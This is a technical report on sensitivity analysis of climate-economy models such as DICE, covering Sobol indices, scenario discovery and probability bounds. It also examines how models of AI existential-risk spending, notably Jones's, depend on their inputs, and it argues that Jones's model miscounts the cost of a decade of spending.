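Nordhaus tested DICE this way in 2008, moving eight inputs by one to six standard deviations. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) reproduces his results for the social cost of carbon, the harm from one more ton of emissions. With every input at its central value, it was $28.10 per ton of carbon. Raising climate sensitivity by one standard deviation increased it to $38.07, and raising productivity growth by one standard deviation increased it to $36.07. At two standard deviations, productivity growth had the larger effect ($48.08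 against $46.44), but at three, climate sensitivity again had the larger effect. The ranking of these two inputs therefore depends on how far the analyst moves them.

Testing only one large change in an input can also miss most of its effect. Emissions in 2105 rose from 19 to 104 billion tons of carbon a year when productivity growth was four standard deviations above its central value, but to only 25 billion when it was six above.

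Changing one input at a time covers very few of the possible combinations, even if each input is tested at many values. If the ranges of eight inputs form the sides of an eight-dimensional cube, every case in a one-at-a-time test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills only 1.6% of the cube's volume. The cases where all the inputs are extreme at once are in the corners, outside the ball.

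### Grids

A grid runs the model at every combination of a few chosen values. For two inputs that can each be low or high, the interaction is

f(high, high) − f(high, low) − f(low, high) + f(low, low),

where f is the result. In the invented model this equals 5 if "high" means above the 90th percentile and 0 if it means the 80th, so the analyst has to include values that are extreme enough. Ackerman's DICE grid worked because it extended to very high values of both inputs.

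A grid of input values shows where bad results begin, which a single summary number can't do. But the number of runs multiplies with each added input. Testing ten values of each input takes 100 runs for two inputs and 100 million for eight. Testing only two values of each of the 51 DICE inputs would take more than 2 quadrillion runs. Analysts therefore use grids for the few inputs they already suspect matter. A grid also gives no probabilities unless the analyst weights its cells.

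### Monte Carlo analysis

A Monte Carlo analysis varies all the inputs at once, so extreme values coincide as often as the assumed distributions imply. With too few runs, they may not coincide at all. Nordhaus's 100 draws of DICE had only a 22% chance of including a case in which two given independent inputs both exceeded their 95th percentiles. An analyst can capture rare cases with fewer runs by drawing more often from the tails and giving those draws less weight in the averages.

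Reed (2012), in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, describes a much larger exercise, which tested more than 8 million combinations of 31 DICE inputs. One set of runs followed a policy calculated with DICE to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. With default inputs, climate losses and emission cuts together cost 3.6% of consumption during one decade, a century from now. When the inputs varied, the median cost was 6.8% and the 95th percentile was 19.4%. Only 14% of the combinations produced a lower cost than the default inputs.

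Those percentiles show that the default case is optimistic, but they don't show which inputs make the other cases worse. Some analysts try to identify those inputs by correlating each one with the result. Anderson and colleagues note that this works poorly when inputs interact. For example, if a result is the product of two independent inputs that are each symmetric around zero, its correlation with each input is zero, even though the two inputs together determine it completely.

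### Sobol indices

The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed a way to divide the variance of a result among the inputs and their interactions. Call the result Y and one of its inputs Xᵢ. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To obtain the top line, fix Xᵢ at some value, average Y over all the other inputs, and find how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total index is

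Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y),

which is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except Xᵢ. It includes the first-order index and every interaction that involves Xᵢ. If the inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to 100% only when there are no interactions.

Take the product of two independent inputs, Y = X₁X₂, with means m₁ and m₂. Each has a coefficient of variation c, meaning that its standard deviation is c times its mean. If X₁ is fixed, the average of Y is X₁m₂, so

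Var(E[Y | X₁]) = c²m₁²m₂².

The average of X₁² is m₁²(1 + c²), and likewise for X₂. The variance of the product is therefore

Var(Y) = m₁²m₂²[(1 + c²)² − 1] = m₁²m₂²(2c² + c⁴).

Dividing gives a first-order index of 1/(2 + c²) for each input. Whatever the two first-order indices leave over is interaction:

1 − 2/(2 + c²) = c²/(2 + c²).

Each total index is (1 + c²)/(2 + c²). With k such inputs, the interaction share is 1 − kc²/[(1 + c²)^k − 1].

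| c | First-order index, two inputs | Total index, two inputs | Interaction share, two inputs | Interaction share, three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | 17% | 83% | 67% | 90% |

A lognormal input has a coefficient of variation (c) of 2 when its 95th percentile is about eight times its median. That much uncertainty is not unusual for the probability of a catastrophe, so a model that multiplies such inputs will show large interactions simply because it multiplies them.

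If Y = X₁X₂, the inputs interact in their effect on Y but not on its logarithm, which is ln X₁ + ln X₂. The same runs, with the same inputs, are extreme on either scale, so a large interaction share doesn't prove that an extreme result needs several extreme inputs.

To estimate the indices, the analyst independently draws two sets of N random combinations of input values. For each input, the analyst makes another set by copying one of the originals and replacing that input's values with those from the other. Comparing the model's results across the sets shows how much they change when only that input changes, or when all the others do. With k inputs this takes N(k + 2) runs, or 33,000 for 31 inputs and an N of 1,000. Anderson and colleagues use methods that estimate sensitivity from a single ordinary Monte Carlo sample, which takes only N runs however many inputs there are.

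Dividing the output variance among inputs requires the inputs to be independent. When inputs are correlated, they jointly account for part of the variance even if the model only adds them, so the sensitivity indices no longer separate the effects of interaction from those of correlation.

### Sobol indices for DICE

Reed applied the method to the present value of total costs under four fixed policies. The table gives the first-order index and then the total index for three inputs. The last column gives a calculated range for the share of variance due to all interactions. This share is at least the largest gap between one input's two indices, and at most 1 minus the sum of all the first-order indices Reed reports.

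| Policy | Damage exponent | Climate sensitivity | Savings rate | All interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 11%, 59% | 8%, 46% | 6%, 38% | 48–67% |
| Best policy in DICE | 11%, 45% | 11%, 43% | 13%, 41% | 34–57% |
| Carbon dioxide below twice pre-industrial | 10%, 34% | 13%, 38% | 21%, 44% | 25–56% |
| Warming below 2 °C | not given | 9%, 18% | 34%, 48% | 14–45% |

Under business as usual, the damage exponent accounts for only 11% of the variance by itself, but 59% when its interactions with other inputs are included. Interactions generally matter less under stricter policies, probably because a steep loss function makes little difference if the planet hardly warms. Under the 2 °C policy, the costs of cutting emissions begin to matter too, including the initial price of a technology that can replace fossil fuels.

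These interactions often involve more than two inputs. For the six inputs Reed reports under business as usual, the gaps between total and first-order indices add up to 177% of the variance. An interaction among three inputs counts in three of those gaps. Since all the interactions together make up at most 67% of the variance, the average interaction, weighted by its share of the variance, must involve at least 2.6 of the six inputs. The largest index for any pair is only 8%. Testing every pair would still miss much of the interaction.

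Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models using global sensitivity*, compared three fixed policies in the same way. They found that testing a short list of inputs one at a time can misidentify which ones matter. They also caution that their ranges don't show how likely each value is. Their indices therefore show how strongly DICE responds across those ranges, and a wider range for the exponent would give it a larger index. Because the policies stay fixed while the inputs change, the indices apply to the forecast cost of each policy, not to the policy that DICE would recommend.

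Anderson and colleagues come closer to following the recommendation. Using Nordhaus's eight inputs and their distributions, they found that interactions between pairs of inputs account for 42% of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance in emissions in 2105. For emissions, the strongest interaction was between climate sensitivity and the coefficient a in the loss function. The coefficient had less effect when sensitivity was low and more when it was high. For the social cost of carbon, the strongest interaction was between productivity growth and the price of the technology that can replace fossil fuels.

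They then varied all 51 inputs by up to 10% either way, in 10,000 runs. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five results they studied. The exponent of the loss function, which was not among the eight, ranked first for the best carbon tax in 2015 and emissions in 2105, and second for the social cost of carbon. Nordhaus had varied the function's coefficient but kept the exponent at 2, so he left out the input that a collapse in DICE depends on most.

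But with a 10% range, the exponent varies only from 1.8 to 2.2 and climate sensitivity only from 2.7 to 3.3 °C. Anderson and colleagues got consistent results with ranges of 5% and 20%. The ranking therefore seems reliable for moderate changes, but none of these ranges includes an extreme value.

The choice of inputs also limits what a larger study can find. *Modeling Uncertainty in Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues) compares several climate-economy models while varying population, productivity and climate sensitivity. It doesn't vary the loss function, whose effect can therefore appear only through differences between the models. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies* (Miftakhova, 2020) argues from tests on DICE that an analysis is trustworthy only if it covers the full ranges of all the inputs.

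*Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action* (Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues, 2019) treats the policy itself as something that can vary. In its improved version of DICE, long-term warming depends mainly on how quickly the world increases its emission cuts, despite wide uncertainty about the climate and the economy. This is another reason to treat inaction as a choice rather than an uncertain input.

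### Why variance can miss the worst 1%

Variance measures the spread of all the results. In the invented model, Z accounts for 80% of the variance. A and B each have a first-order index of 1.8% and a total index of 18%, so an analyst who ranked the inputs by either index would study Z first. But among the worst 1% of runs, 95% have both A and B above their 90th percentiles.

When results have fat tails, a few enormous ones can supply most of the variance, and the estimated sensitivity indices then change from one sample to the next. If the variance is infinite, the indices do not exist. Under Weitzman's probabilities, for example, squared warming would have infinite variance if there were no upper limit on warming.

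Anderson and colleagues prefer a measure called δ for skewed results. It compares the full distribution of the result with the distribution when one input is known:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ],

where f is the probability density of the result. δ is 0 if the input and the result are independent and can't exceed 1. Unlike a Sobol index, it stays the same if the analyst takes the logarithm of the result, and it remains valid when inputs are correlated. But it also covers the whole distribution, and the worst 1% is a small part of that. In the invented model, δ is only about 0.02 for A.

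One way to focus on the tail is to replace the result with a variable that equals 1 if the loss exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and calculate Sobol indices for that variable. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the invented model's loss, the total index of Z falls from 80% to 9%, while those of A and B rise from 18% to 87%.

These indices can also distinguish a disaster that requires two extreme inputs from one that requires only one. Suppose two independent inputs each have probability p of being extreme. If the disaster occurs only when both are extreme, the interaction share is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 90% when p is 5%. If it occurs when either is extreme, the share is p/(2 − p), which is 2.6% for the same p.

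An analyst can also fix an input at its median, run the model again and see how far the 99th percentile of the loss falls. In the invented model, it falls from 3.3 to 2.3 whether the analyst fixes A, B or both, because fixing either input prevents the extra loss.

All of these tail measures need many more runs than ordinary indices. A sample of 10,000 contains only 100 results in the worst 1%.

### Scenario discovery

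Scenario discovery identifies the inputs that produce bad results. The analyst runs the model thousands of times, marks the runs that count as failures, and uses an algorithm to search for combinations of input ranges where failures are common. A widely used algorithm starts with the full range of every input. It cuts off the thin slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, and repeats this until it is left with a small box, made up of a range for each input. The analyst judges the box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and by its density, the share of runs inside it that are failures.

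The method works well on the invented model if failure means a loss above the 99th percentile. The box with A and B above their 90th percentiles has 95% coverage and 95% density. The method works less well on a model that multiplies its inputs, because many combinations of high and moderate inputs give the same product. If two equally spread lognormal inputs are multiplied and the top 5% of products count as failures, a box with both inputs above their 88th percentiles contains only failures but covers just 30% of them. An analyst who reported only that box would overstate how much failure depends on both inputs being extreme.

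In *Redefining Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2019 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Lingeswaran applied scenario discovery to DICE. Lingeswaran rebuilt the model to run with a fixed policy and combined three distributions of climate sensitivity with three loss functions. An algorithm grouped the resulting paths by shape, and Lingeswaran then examined the inputs behind the worst group. Nordhaus's best policy failed in 328 of 30,000 scenarios. In all of these failures, climate sensitivity was drawn from a lognormal distribution or the even fatter-tailed Cauchy distribution.

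The outcomes were disastrous only when such a distribution was combined with a steep loss function like Weitzman's. Lingeswaran's result agrees with Ackerman's, though the two used different search methods. The failure rate of 1.1% is less informative because it depends on how often each distribution and loss function was sampled.

### When the dependence is unknown

All these methods need some assumption about how the inputs depend on one another. Probability bounds analysis replaces that assumption with a range. If one input is extreme with probability p and another with probability q, the chance that both are extreme must lie between

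max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

For probabilities of 60% and 70%, this gives 30% to 60%, compared with 42% if the inputs are independent.

Iskandar extends this idea to whole models. Each poorly known input gets an upper and a lower limit on its cumulative distribution instead of a single curve. In the animal-inspection example, the analysis divides the distributions of four inputs into 20 slices each and finds the lowest and highest expected loss for each of the 160,000 combinations. An optimization program then spreads probability over the combinations to make a large loss as likely or as unlikely as possible, without changing the distribution of any single input.

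The four inputs are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak and two measures of the test's accuracy. If the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak are independent of each other and of the test's accuracy, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is at most 47.5%. If nothing is known about how those two inputs relate to the test's accuracy, that maximum rises to 52.5%. The highest possible median loss also rises, from 2.9 million to 3.1 million, but the lowest stays at about 0.3 million, so dependence matters mostly for the bad outcomes in this example.

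Such bounds show whether a conclusion holds under every possible dependence between inputs, but not which inputs cause the extreme results. The calculation also becomes very large, as twenty inputs with only five slices each give 95 trillion combinations. Iskandar suggests examining a sample of them.

### A direct test

The claim that extreme results need several extreme inputs can be tested by counting. The following procedure is not a standard method but a formulation made for this purpose:

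1. Choose a threshold for the result and a percentile for the inputs, such as the 95th, measured in the direction that makes the result worse.
2. Run a Monte Carlo analysis with all the inputs varying, and keep the runs that cross the threshold.
3. Count how many of those runs have no input beyond the chosen percentile, how many have one, and how many have several.
4. In each of those runs, keep one input at its value and set all the others to their medians. Check whether the result still crosses the threshold, and repeat this for each input.
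5. Repeat the test with a higher threshold for the result.

The table covers two models, each a product of two independent inputs. In one, both inputs are lognormal with equal spread. The other is the earlier example of a fat-tailed input with an index of 1.5 and a lognormal input with a σ of 0.5. Each cell gives the calculated share of threshold-crossing runs with neither, one and both inputs beyond their 95th percentiles.

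| Threshold for the result | Two equal lognormal inputs | One fat-tailed input |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 25%, 70%, 5% | 16%, 79%, 5% |
| 99th percentile | 0%, 75%, 25% | 0%, 82%, 18% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0%, 31%, 69% | 0%, 81%, 19% |

The two models look similar at the lower thresholds and differ clearly only at the 99.9th percentile, where both inputs are usually extreme in the lognormal model but not in the fat-tailed one. Step 4 shows the difference at a lower threshold. Among runs beyond the 99th percentile, one input alone would have been enough to make the result extreme in only 6% of cases in the lognormal model, compared with 60% in the fat-tailed model. When only one input in the lognormal model has passed its 95th percentile, the other is usually still well above its median, and the result would not be extreme without that higher value.

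The count also depends on the percentile above which an input is considered extreme. Among the lognormal model's results beyond the 99th percentile, both inputs are above their 80th percentile in 84% of cases, but above their 99th in only 1%. Someone could therefore support or reject the claim by choosing a convenient percentile, so the analyst should fix it before looking at the results.

When a model has many inputs, the analyst needs to compare its bad runs with ordinary runs. If 31 inputs are independent, 46% of all runs have at least two inputs beyond their 95th percentiles by chance. Finding two or more extreme inputs in a bad run therefore means little unless this happens in more than 46% of bad runs, or the analyst counts only the inputs that affect the result.

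The calculation below applies the same test to the DICE-2007 loss function, using Ackerman and colleagues' distributions for climate sensitivity and the damage exponent. It treats the two inputs as independent, takes warming as equal to climate sensitivity, and leaves out economic growth and the speed of warming. The 95th percentiles are 6.9 °C for climate sensitivity and 4.2 for the exponent.

| Share of output lost | Chance | Neither input extreme | Only sensitivity extreme | Only exponent extreme | Both extreme | One input alone is enough |
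|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5.9% | 40% | 32% | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| At least 90% | 0.85% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 29% | 0.2% |
| At least 99% | 0.06% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 74% | 0% |

When half of output is lost, often neither input is beyond its 95th percentile. When 90% is lost, usually only one input is that extreme, but the other almost always has to be above its median. Both inputs are usually extreme only when the loss is nearly total. Only climate sensitivity ever causes losses this large on its own. With sensitivity at its median of 2.9 °C, even an exponent of 5 would produce a loss of only 37%.

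## Do models of existential risk from AI need extreme inputs to recommend large spending?

Jones's model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year on AI safety with every input at an ordinary value, whereas a collapse in DICE requires a steep loss function and usually another extreme input. But Jones's model appears to include only a fraction of what a decade of spending would cost. With the full cost included, it recommends large spending only if the risk is several percent or if several inputs favor spending at once. Much smaller budgets can pass a cost-benefit test even when neither condition holds.

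### How the model reaches 15.8%

In the model, people spend a share s of output on safety for T years. At the end of that time, humanity either dies out or survives, and the risk of extinction is

δ(s) = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)].

The table describes the inputs and gives their values in the January 2025 version of Jones's model. In the Monte Carlo analysis, every value within a range is equally likely and the inputs are independent.

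| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

The best share of output to spend satisfies

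s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the effectiveness of spending (the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%), δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious round numbers, with η at 0.01, δ at 1% and v at 180, and gets 1.8% of GDP. The full model gives a much higher figure, mainly because spending is more effective in it. The March 2025 version adds a table in which η is 0.275 at the central values and ranges from 0.058 to 0.701 across the variations.

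The main results are the same in both versions, though Jones softened some of the wording. Spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal" in January and "could be optimal" in March. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that 1% at more than $310 billion and reports the same average as before, slightly above 8%.

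When one input is changed at a time, the lowest recommended spending is 5.9% of GDP, which occurs when money can remove only a fifth of the risk. In the Monte Carlo analysis, 65.1% of runs recommend spending at least 1% of GDP.

The contrast with DICE arises partly from comparing a recommendation from Jones's model with a forecast from DICE. DICE's recommended emission cuts also became stricter when only one input rose. A bigger difference is that the ordinary case in Jones's model includes a 1% chance that everyone dies, while no default run of DICE includes an abrupt catastrophe.

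### When the model recommends nothing

The model recommends no spending if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

ξT × WTP < 1.

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The risk arrives after ten years of life have passed, and the remaining life is then worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The test value is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

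Halving the risk lowers WTP to 0.3, and halving the effectiveness lowers ξ to 0.25. The test value is then 0.25 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.75, which is below 1, so the best spending is zero. Jones's exact formula gives 4.2 for the central case and 0.88 after both changes, so the conclusion is the same.

A single low input can also reduce recommended spending to zero, so this result doesn't depend on a rare coincidence of low inputs. Jones notes that cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its central value is enough. With the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, the exact formula gives zero spending when δ₀ or φ is in the lowest 11% of its range, or when ξ is in the lowest 14%. These chances add up to 35%, close to the 33.1% of runs that give zero spending when all the inputs vary.

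### What the uniform distributions contribute

A uniform distribution from 0 to 2% makes very small risks unlikely, since it puts 90% of the probability above 0.2%. Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 might prefer a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to each tenfold range. The table compares the uniform distribution with a log-uniform one from 0.002% to 2%, using Jones's equations with the other inputs at their central values.

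| Distribution of the risk | Average risk | Chance that zero is best | Average recommendation | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 12% | 13.7% of GDP | 15.8% of GDP |
| Log-uniform | 0.29% | 69% | 3.6% of GDP | 2.3% of GDP |

The maximum risk is the same in both rows, but the best single policy differs by a factor of about seven. The last two columns differ because the average recommendation comes from runs in which the planner knows the true risk. A government that must choose without knowing the true risk should act on the average risk, since the benefit of spending is proportional to the risk.

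Whether the risk and φ are independent matters less here. If a high risk always came with a low φ, perhaps because both reflect how hard AI systems are to control, the average removable risk would be 0.33% instead of 0.5%. If a high risk always came with a high φ, it would be 0.67%. The highest of these averages is about twice the lowest, a much narrower range than the uncertainty about the risk itself.

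### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

By a simple check, the model's central recommendation costs about four times as much as it is worth. Spending 15.8% of an average income of $85,000 for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. In Jones's table of results, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the sacrifice as a share of consumption over ten years. The equation then compares the two as if the period lasted one year, so it counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. Treating the 15.8% as a single year's spending wouldn't justify it either, because it would cost about $13,000 a person and remove only 0.05 percentage points of risk, worth about $5,000.

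The next table shows the best yearly spending, recalculated with the sacrifice counted in all ten years. This report adds the combined case and the two highest risks to Jones's own variations.

| Inputs changed from their central values | Jones's equation | All ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
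| Both of these changes | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Risk is 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The corrected model behaves more like DICE. Either a 2% risk or highly effective spending alone leaves the recommendation at zero, but together they raise it to 3.7% of GDP. With the other inputs at their central values, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, slightly more than the top of Jones's range. Across all of Jones's ranges, spending nothing would be best in about 85% of runs, or about half if the risk could be as high as 10%.

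Jones's comparison with Covid-19 supports a similar conclusion. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. That is still about $400 billion a year, though far below 15.8% of GDP. The comparison is rough, since Jones concedes that nobody knows whether the pandemic spending was optimal.

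The error doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's analysis, which compares total costs with total benefits, or Growiec and Prettner's separate model, which also supports large sacrifices to remove a small risk.

### Where the probabilities come from

The corrected recommendation is zero at a risk of 1% and 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%, so it matters where the probability comes from. It can't be estimated from past extinctions caused by AI, because there are none. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

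These answers are weak evidence for the risk in Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley cite an earlier survey in which researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari adds that people judge small probabilities badly, and quotes critics who consider the survey's questions slanted toward existential risk. The 5% figure also includes permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and is not limited to ten years.

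Ord gets his estimate of 10% over a century by multiplying two judgments, a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Spread evenly, the risk is about 1% per decade, the central value in Jones's model. The corrected recommendation also depends on the timing of the risk, and would rise from zero to 15.8% of GDP if the entire 10% fell in the next ten years.

Some analysts break the risk into more steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step toward a catastrophe and multiplied the probabilities together. He later settled on a total above 10% by 2070. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates examined how uncertainty about the individual probabilities affects the total. Bates arrived at a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

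Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, and each has a probability of either 90% or 30%, with even odds. The average probability of a catastrophe is 0.6^6, or 4.7%, but the median is 2.0%. The true probability is below the average in 66% of cases, because a few low-probability steps are enough to make the product small.

Bates argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. That justifies reporting the whole distribution, but a cost-benefit model still requires the average. If a measure removes a fixed share of the risk, its expected benefit depends on the average risk of 4.7%, even though most of the possible values are lower.

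In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one commenter called the geometric mean of the odds a good default for combining forecasts from equally informed people, though with exceptions. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, this method gives 9%, while the ordinary average is 25.5%. If the two numbers are the chances of catastrophe in two equally likely states of the world, the overall chance is 25.5%, and the geometric mean would understate the expected loss. It may still be useful for summarizing forecasters' opinions.

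Simulation results can look precise despite the same uncertainty. One simulation, in a June 2026 preprint, uses a bowtie diagram, which places threats on the left, loss of control over AI in the middle and consequences on the right. For each of six threats, the simulation multiplies a starting probability by the chances that two or three safeguards fail, then adds the six results. Its median estimate of the chance of losing control by 2070 is 12.8%, with a 90% range of only 11.3% to 14.4%.

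That range is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values of some inputs cancel low values of others. Setting every input to the low end of its stated range gives 4%, and setting every input to the high end gives 30%. Neither case is likely, but the inputs could easily be correlated. For example, limits on computing power guard against three of the six threats, but the simulation draws their chance of failure separately for each threat.

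*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to estimate losses. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process as new scenarios emerged.

They take the idea from a US terrorism insurance program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from events that have never happened. One scenario places a car bomb containing radioactive cesium at a named street corner in Atlanta and specifies the wind speed and direction. An insurer can work out which of its policies the bomb would affect. This is easier than estimating the total loss from terrorism.

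In the simplest mathematical version of the proposal, total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events by time t and each Z is the loss from one event. This version assumes that the number of events is independent of their size. The assumption could understate joint extremes if the same technical failure made accidents both more frequent and more severe. The proposal would at least make analysts describe how a loss occurs, but underwriters would still have to judge the probability of events without precedent.

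### How much risk a dollar removes

Even a well-supported probability of extinction wouldn't show how far spending could lower it. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At the same rate, $400 billion would lower it by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion package would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much.

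Part of the gap is due to scope, since Shulman and Thornley's figure also covers nuclear war, pandemics and disasters short of extinction. Nobody has measured the effect of spending in either case, but Shulman and Thornley can support the pandemic part of their package with an observed frequency. A pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 has occurred about once a century, whereas there is no comparable record for AI.

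AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package over ten years. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, as they calculate, then $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. That is about one part in 650 of a 1% risk, or one part in 65 of a 0.1% risk. Spending this much can therefore be justified without assuming an extreme probability, provided the money has some effect.

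The recommended amount also depends on how risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's formula, the first dollar has a limited effect, so the best amount to spend can be zero. If each 1% increase in spending always lowered the risk by the same percentage, the first dollars would be extremely effective and some spending would always be worthwhile. If spending achieved nothing below a minimum scale, the best policy would be either to spend nothing or to fund a large program.

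Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Many proposed safety measures would also slow or redirect development, so their cost includes the loss of some of AI's benefits. Lashkari puts US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would be many times that, and it is unclear what the money would buy.

### When the utility function decides the answer

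Jones's earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma" (2024), asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the main thought experiment, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Jones reports these maximum acceptable risks:

| Assumption | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion of 1 | 33% |
| Risk aversion of 2 or 3 | 2% or less |
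| Risk aversion of 3, and AI halves mortality | 25% |

A simpler version that Lashkari sets out shows why risk aversion matters so much. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should stop when

u(c)/[u′(c)c] = 10%/1% = 10.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is now about 6. With a risk aversion of 1, it equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today, and it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk is 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, the left side is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when people are 1.57 times as rich. That takes 4.5 years, by which time the total risk is 4%.

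Lashkari notes that the rate at which the value of a statistical life rises with income implies a risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values the left side never reaches 10, so people would never stop using AI, whatever the total risk. Changing this one uncertain input can therefore move the acceptable risk from a few percent to any level, even if the probability of extinction stays the same.

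Risk aversion has a much smaller effect in Jones's spending model. Changing it from 2 to 1 raises the original recommendation from 15.8% to 18.0% of GDP, and changing it to 3 lowers the recommendation to 14.2%. This is because the model fixes the value of life separately, so risk aversion affects only how much people dislike giving up consumption.

People with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% risk of dying from AI if AI can cure cancer and heart disease, because their risk of dying from disease would fall. A person who cares only about their own survival can treat the two kinds of death as equivalent. Someone who also values the survival of humanity would consider death from AI worse, because deaths from disease leave other people alive.

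### Whether extinction costs the sum of the lives lost

A related problem is that the spending models calculate the cost of extinction by adding up the value of individual lives. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroid defense to test whether governments behave as if this were right. US spending of about $3 billion may have halved the risk of a strike fatal to the country, a reduction of about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, this implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses after allowing for age. With a value that low, even Jones's original equation recommends no spending.

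Chevalier's figure is probably too low because it treats a strike anywhere in the United States by an asteroid that could destroy a city as if it killed the whole population. Including only asteroids that could end civilization raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still far below the official figures.

But governments may be spending too little. In a 2023 survey cited by Chevalier, 60% of American adults said that asteroid defense should be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge low probabilities, and that countries may rely on others to pay. Both explanations weaken the case for treating past budgets as a measure of what people want.

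The incentive to let others pay is likely to be greater for AI, because countries also profit from developing it. If one country slows down, another may speed up and cancel the reduction in risk. That would make spending less effective, and its effectiveness is already one of the least certain inputs. An international agreement could make spending more effective, so the value of a national safety budget depends partly on what other countries do.

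Lashkari also asks how to choose under such uncertainty. A planner who is averse to ambiguity, meaning unknown probabilities, might choose the policy that is best under the highest plausible risk. If that risk is 10%, the corrected model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP, however unlikely that figure for the risk is to be correct. Under this rule, a single extreme input can set the budget, and the result depends on who decides which risks are plausible.

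Society could also adjust its spending as people use AI and learn more about it, instead of deciding only once. This favors starting with measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, if warnings come before the catastrophe. Jones's model has no such warnings, since the risk arrives all at once after a fixed number of years. If that is realistic, waiting to learn more means losing years in which spending could have helped.

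## May a regulator set aside a result that needs several extreme inputs?

A regulator who learns that DICE usually collapses only when two inputs are extreme may want to leave the collapse out of the decision. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The result needs several extreme inputs.
2. Such a combination is very improbable.
3. It therefore adds little to the expected loss.
4. If the world does turn out that way, people will learn of it in time to change course.

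Nordhaus used points like the first and last of these against the dismal theorem, but he also warns analysts to take great care to include rare events when uncertainty is deep. The weakest part of the argument is the step from a low probability to a small expected loss, which can fail even when the combination of extreme inputs is improbable.

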